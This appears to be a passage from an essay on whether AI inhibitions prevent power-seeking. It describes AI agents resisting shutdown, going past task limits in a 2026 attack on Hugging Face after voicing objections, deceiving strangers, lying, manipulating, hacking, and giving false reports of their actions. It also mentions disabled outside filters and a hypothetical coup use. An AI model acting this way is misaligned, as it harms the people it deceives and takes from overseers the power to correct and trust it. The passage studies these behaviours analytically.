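Thorstad took GPT-4o's answer about curing cancer as evidence that language models understand the need to balance one aim against others. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face supports the claim that they understand this. The agents involved could state the limits of their task quite accurately, and some raised ethical objections unprompted. But the great majority then carried on, so a model's ability to explain what it shouldn't do is weak evidence that it won't do it.

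Thorstad could fairly answer that these systems were very far from disempowering humanity. They were trying to pass a test, and the few things they refused to do tended to involve deceiving strangers or destroying property. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, he argues that a catastrophe would harm many of the goals of any agent that gives some weight to human welfare. A system that cheats in a hacking test may therefore refuse to do something much worse. That is possible, but the Mythos agent did deceive strangers for an equally trivial goal, which suggests that an agent with a modest goal may still use extreme methods, at least when it sees no other way to succeed.

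Between them, the systems tested in July lied, manipulated, hacked and did other things people would object to. Carlsmith hopes that inhibitions against such behaviour might block most routes to control. The systems had been asked to hack something in the tests, which may have weakened their reluctance to hack anything else. METR could publish only part of what it learned about how OpenAI trained its research model, so we don't know how hard anyone had tried to instil such inhibitions in it. OpenAI and AISI had also switched off the filters that block a model's actions from outside, which explains why the attempts got so far but not why the models made them.

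Inhibitions work in some conditions. A clear instruction stopped nearly all shutdown resistance in o3 and GPT-5, and GPT-5.5 attacked nobody in AISI's simulation. But this restraint doesn't seem to be stable from one version to the next, so a developer that has made one model safe can't assume the next will be safe too. GPT-6 Astra attacked far more often than its predecessors, and GPT-6.1 Astra was even less reliable.

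A general who wanted to use such systems in a coup would find it useful that they might break a legal limit to complete the task he set. But he would also be alarmed that they might exceed his orders and give him a false report of what they had done.

One could test whether an AI system seeks control for its own sake or as a means to another goal by meeting that goal and seeing whether the system gives up control. The DeepMind researchers came close to this when they clarified what the models had to do, and the models stopped resisting shutdown. In the Hugging Face case, the test would require telling the agents truthfully how the scoring worked and seeing whether they gave up the access they had gained. METR could not try this with the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it after the attack.
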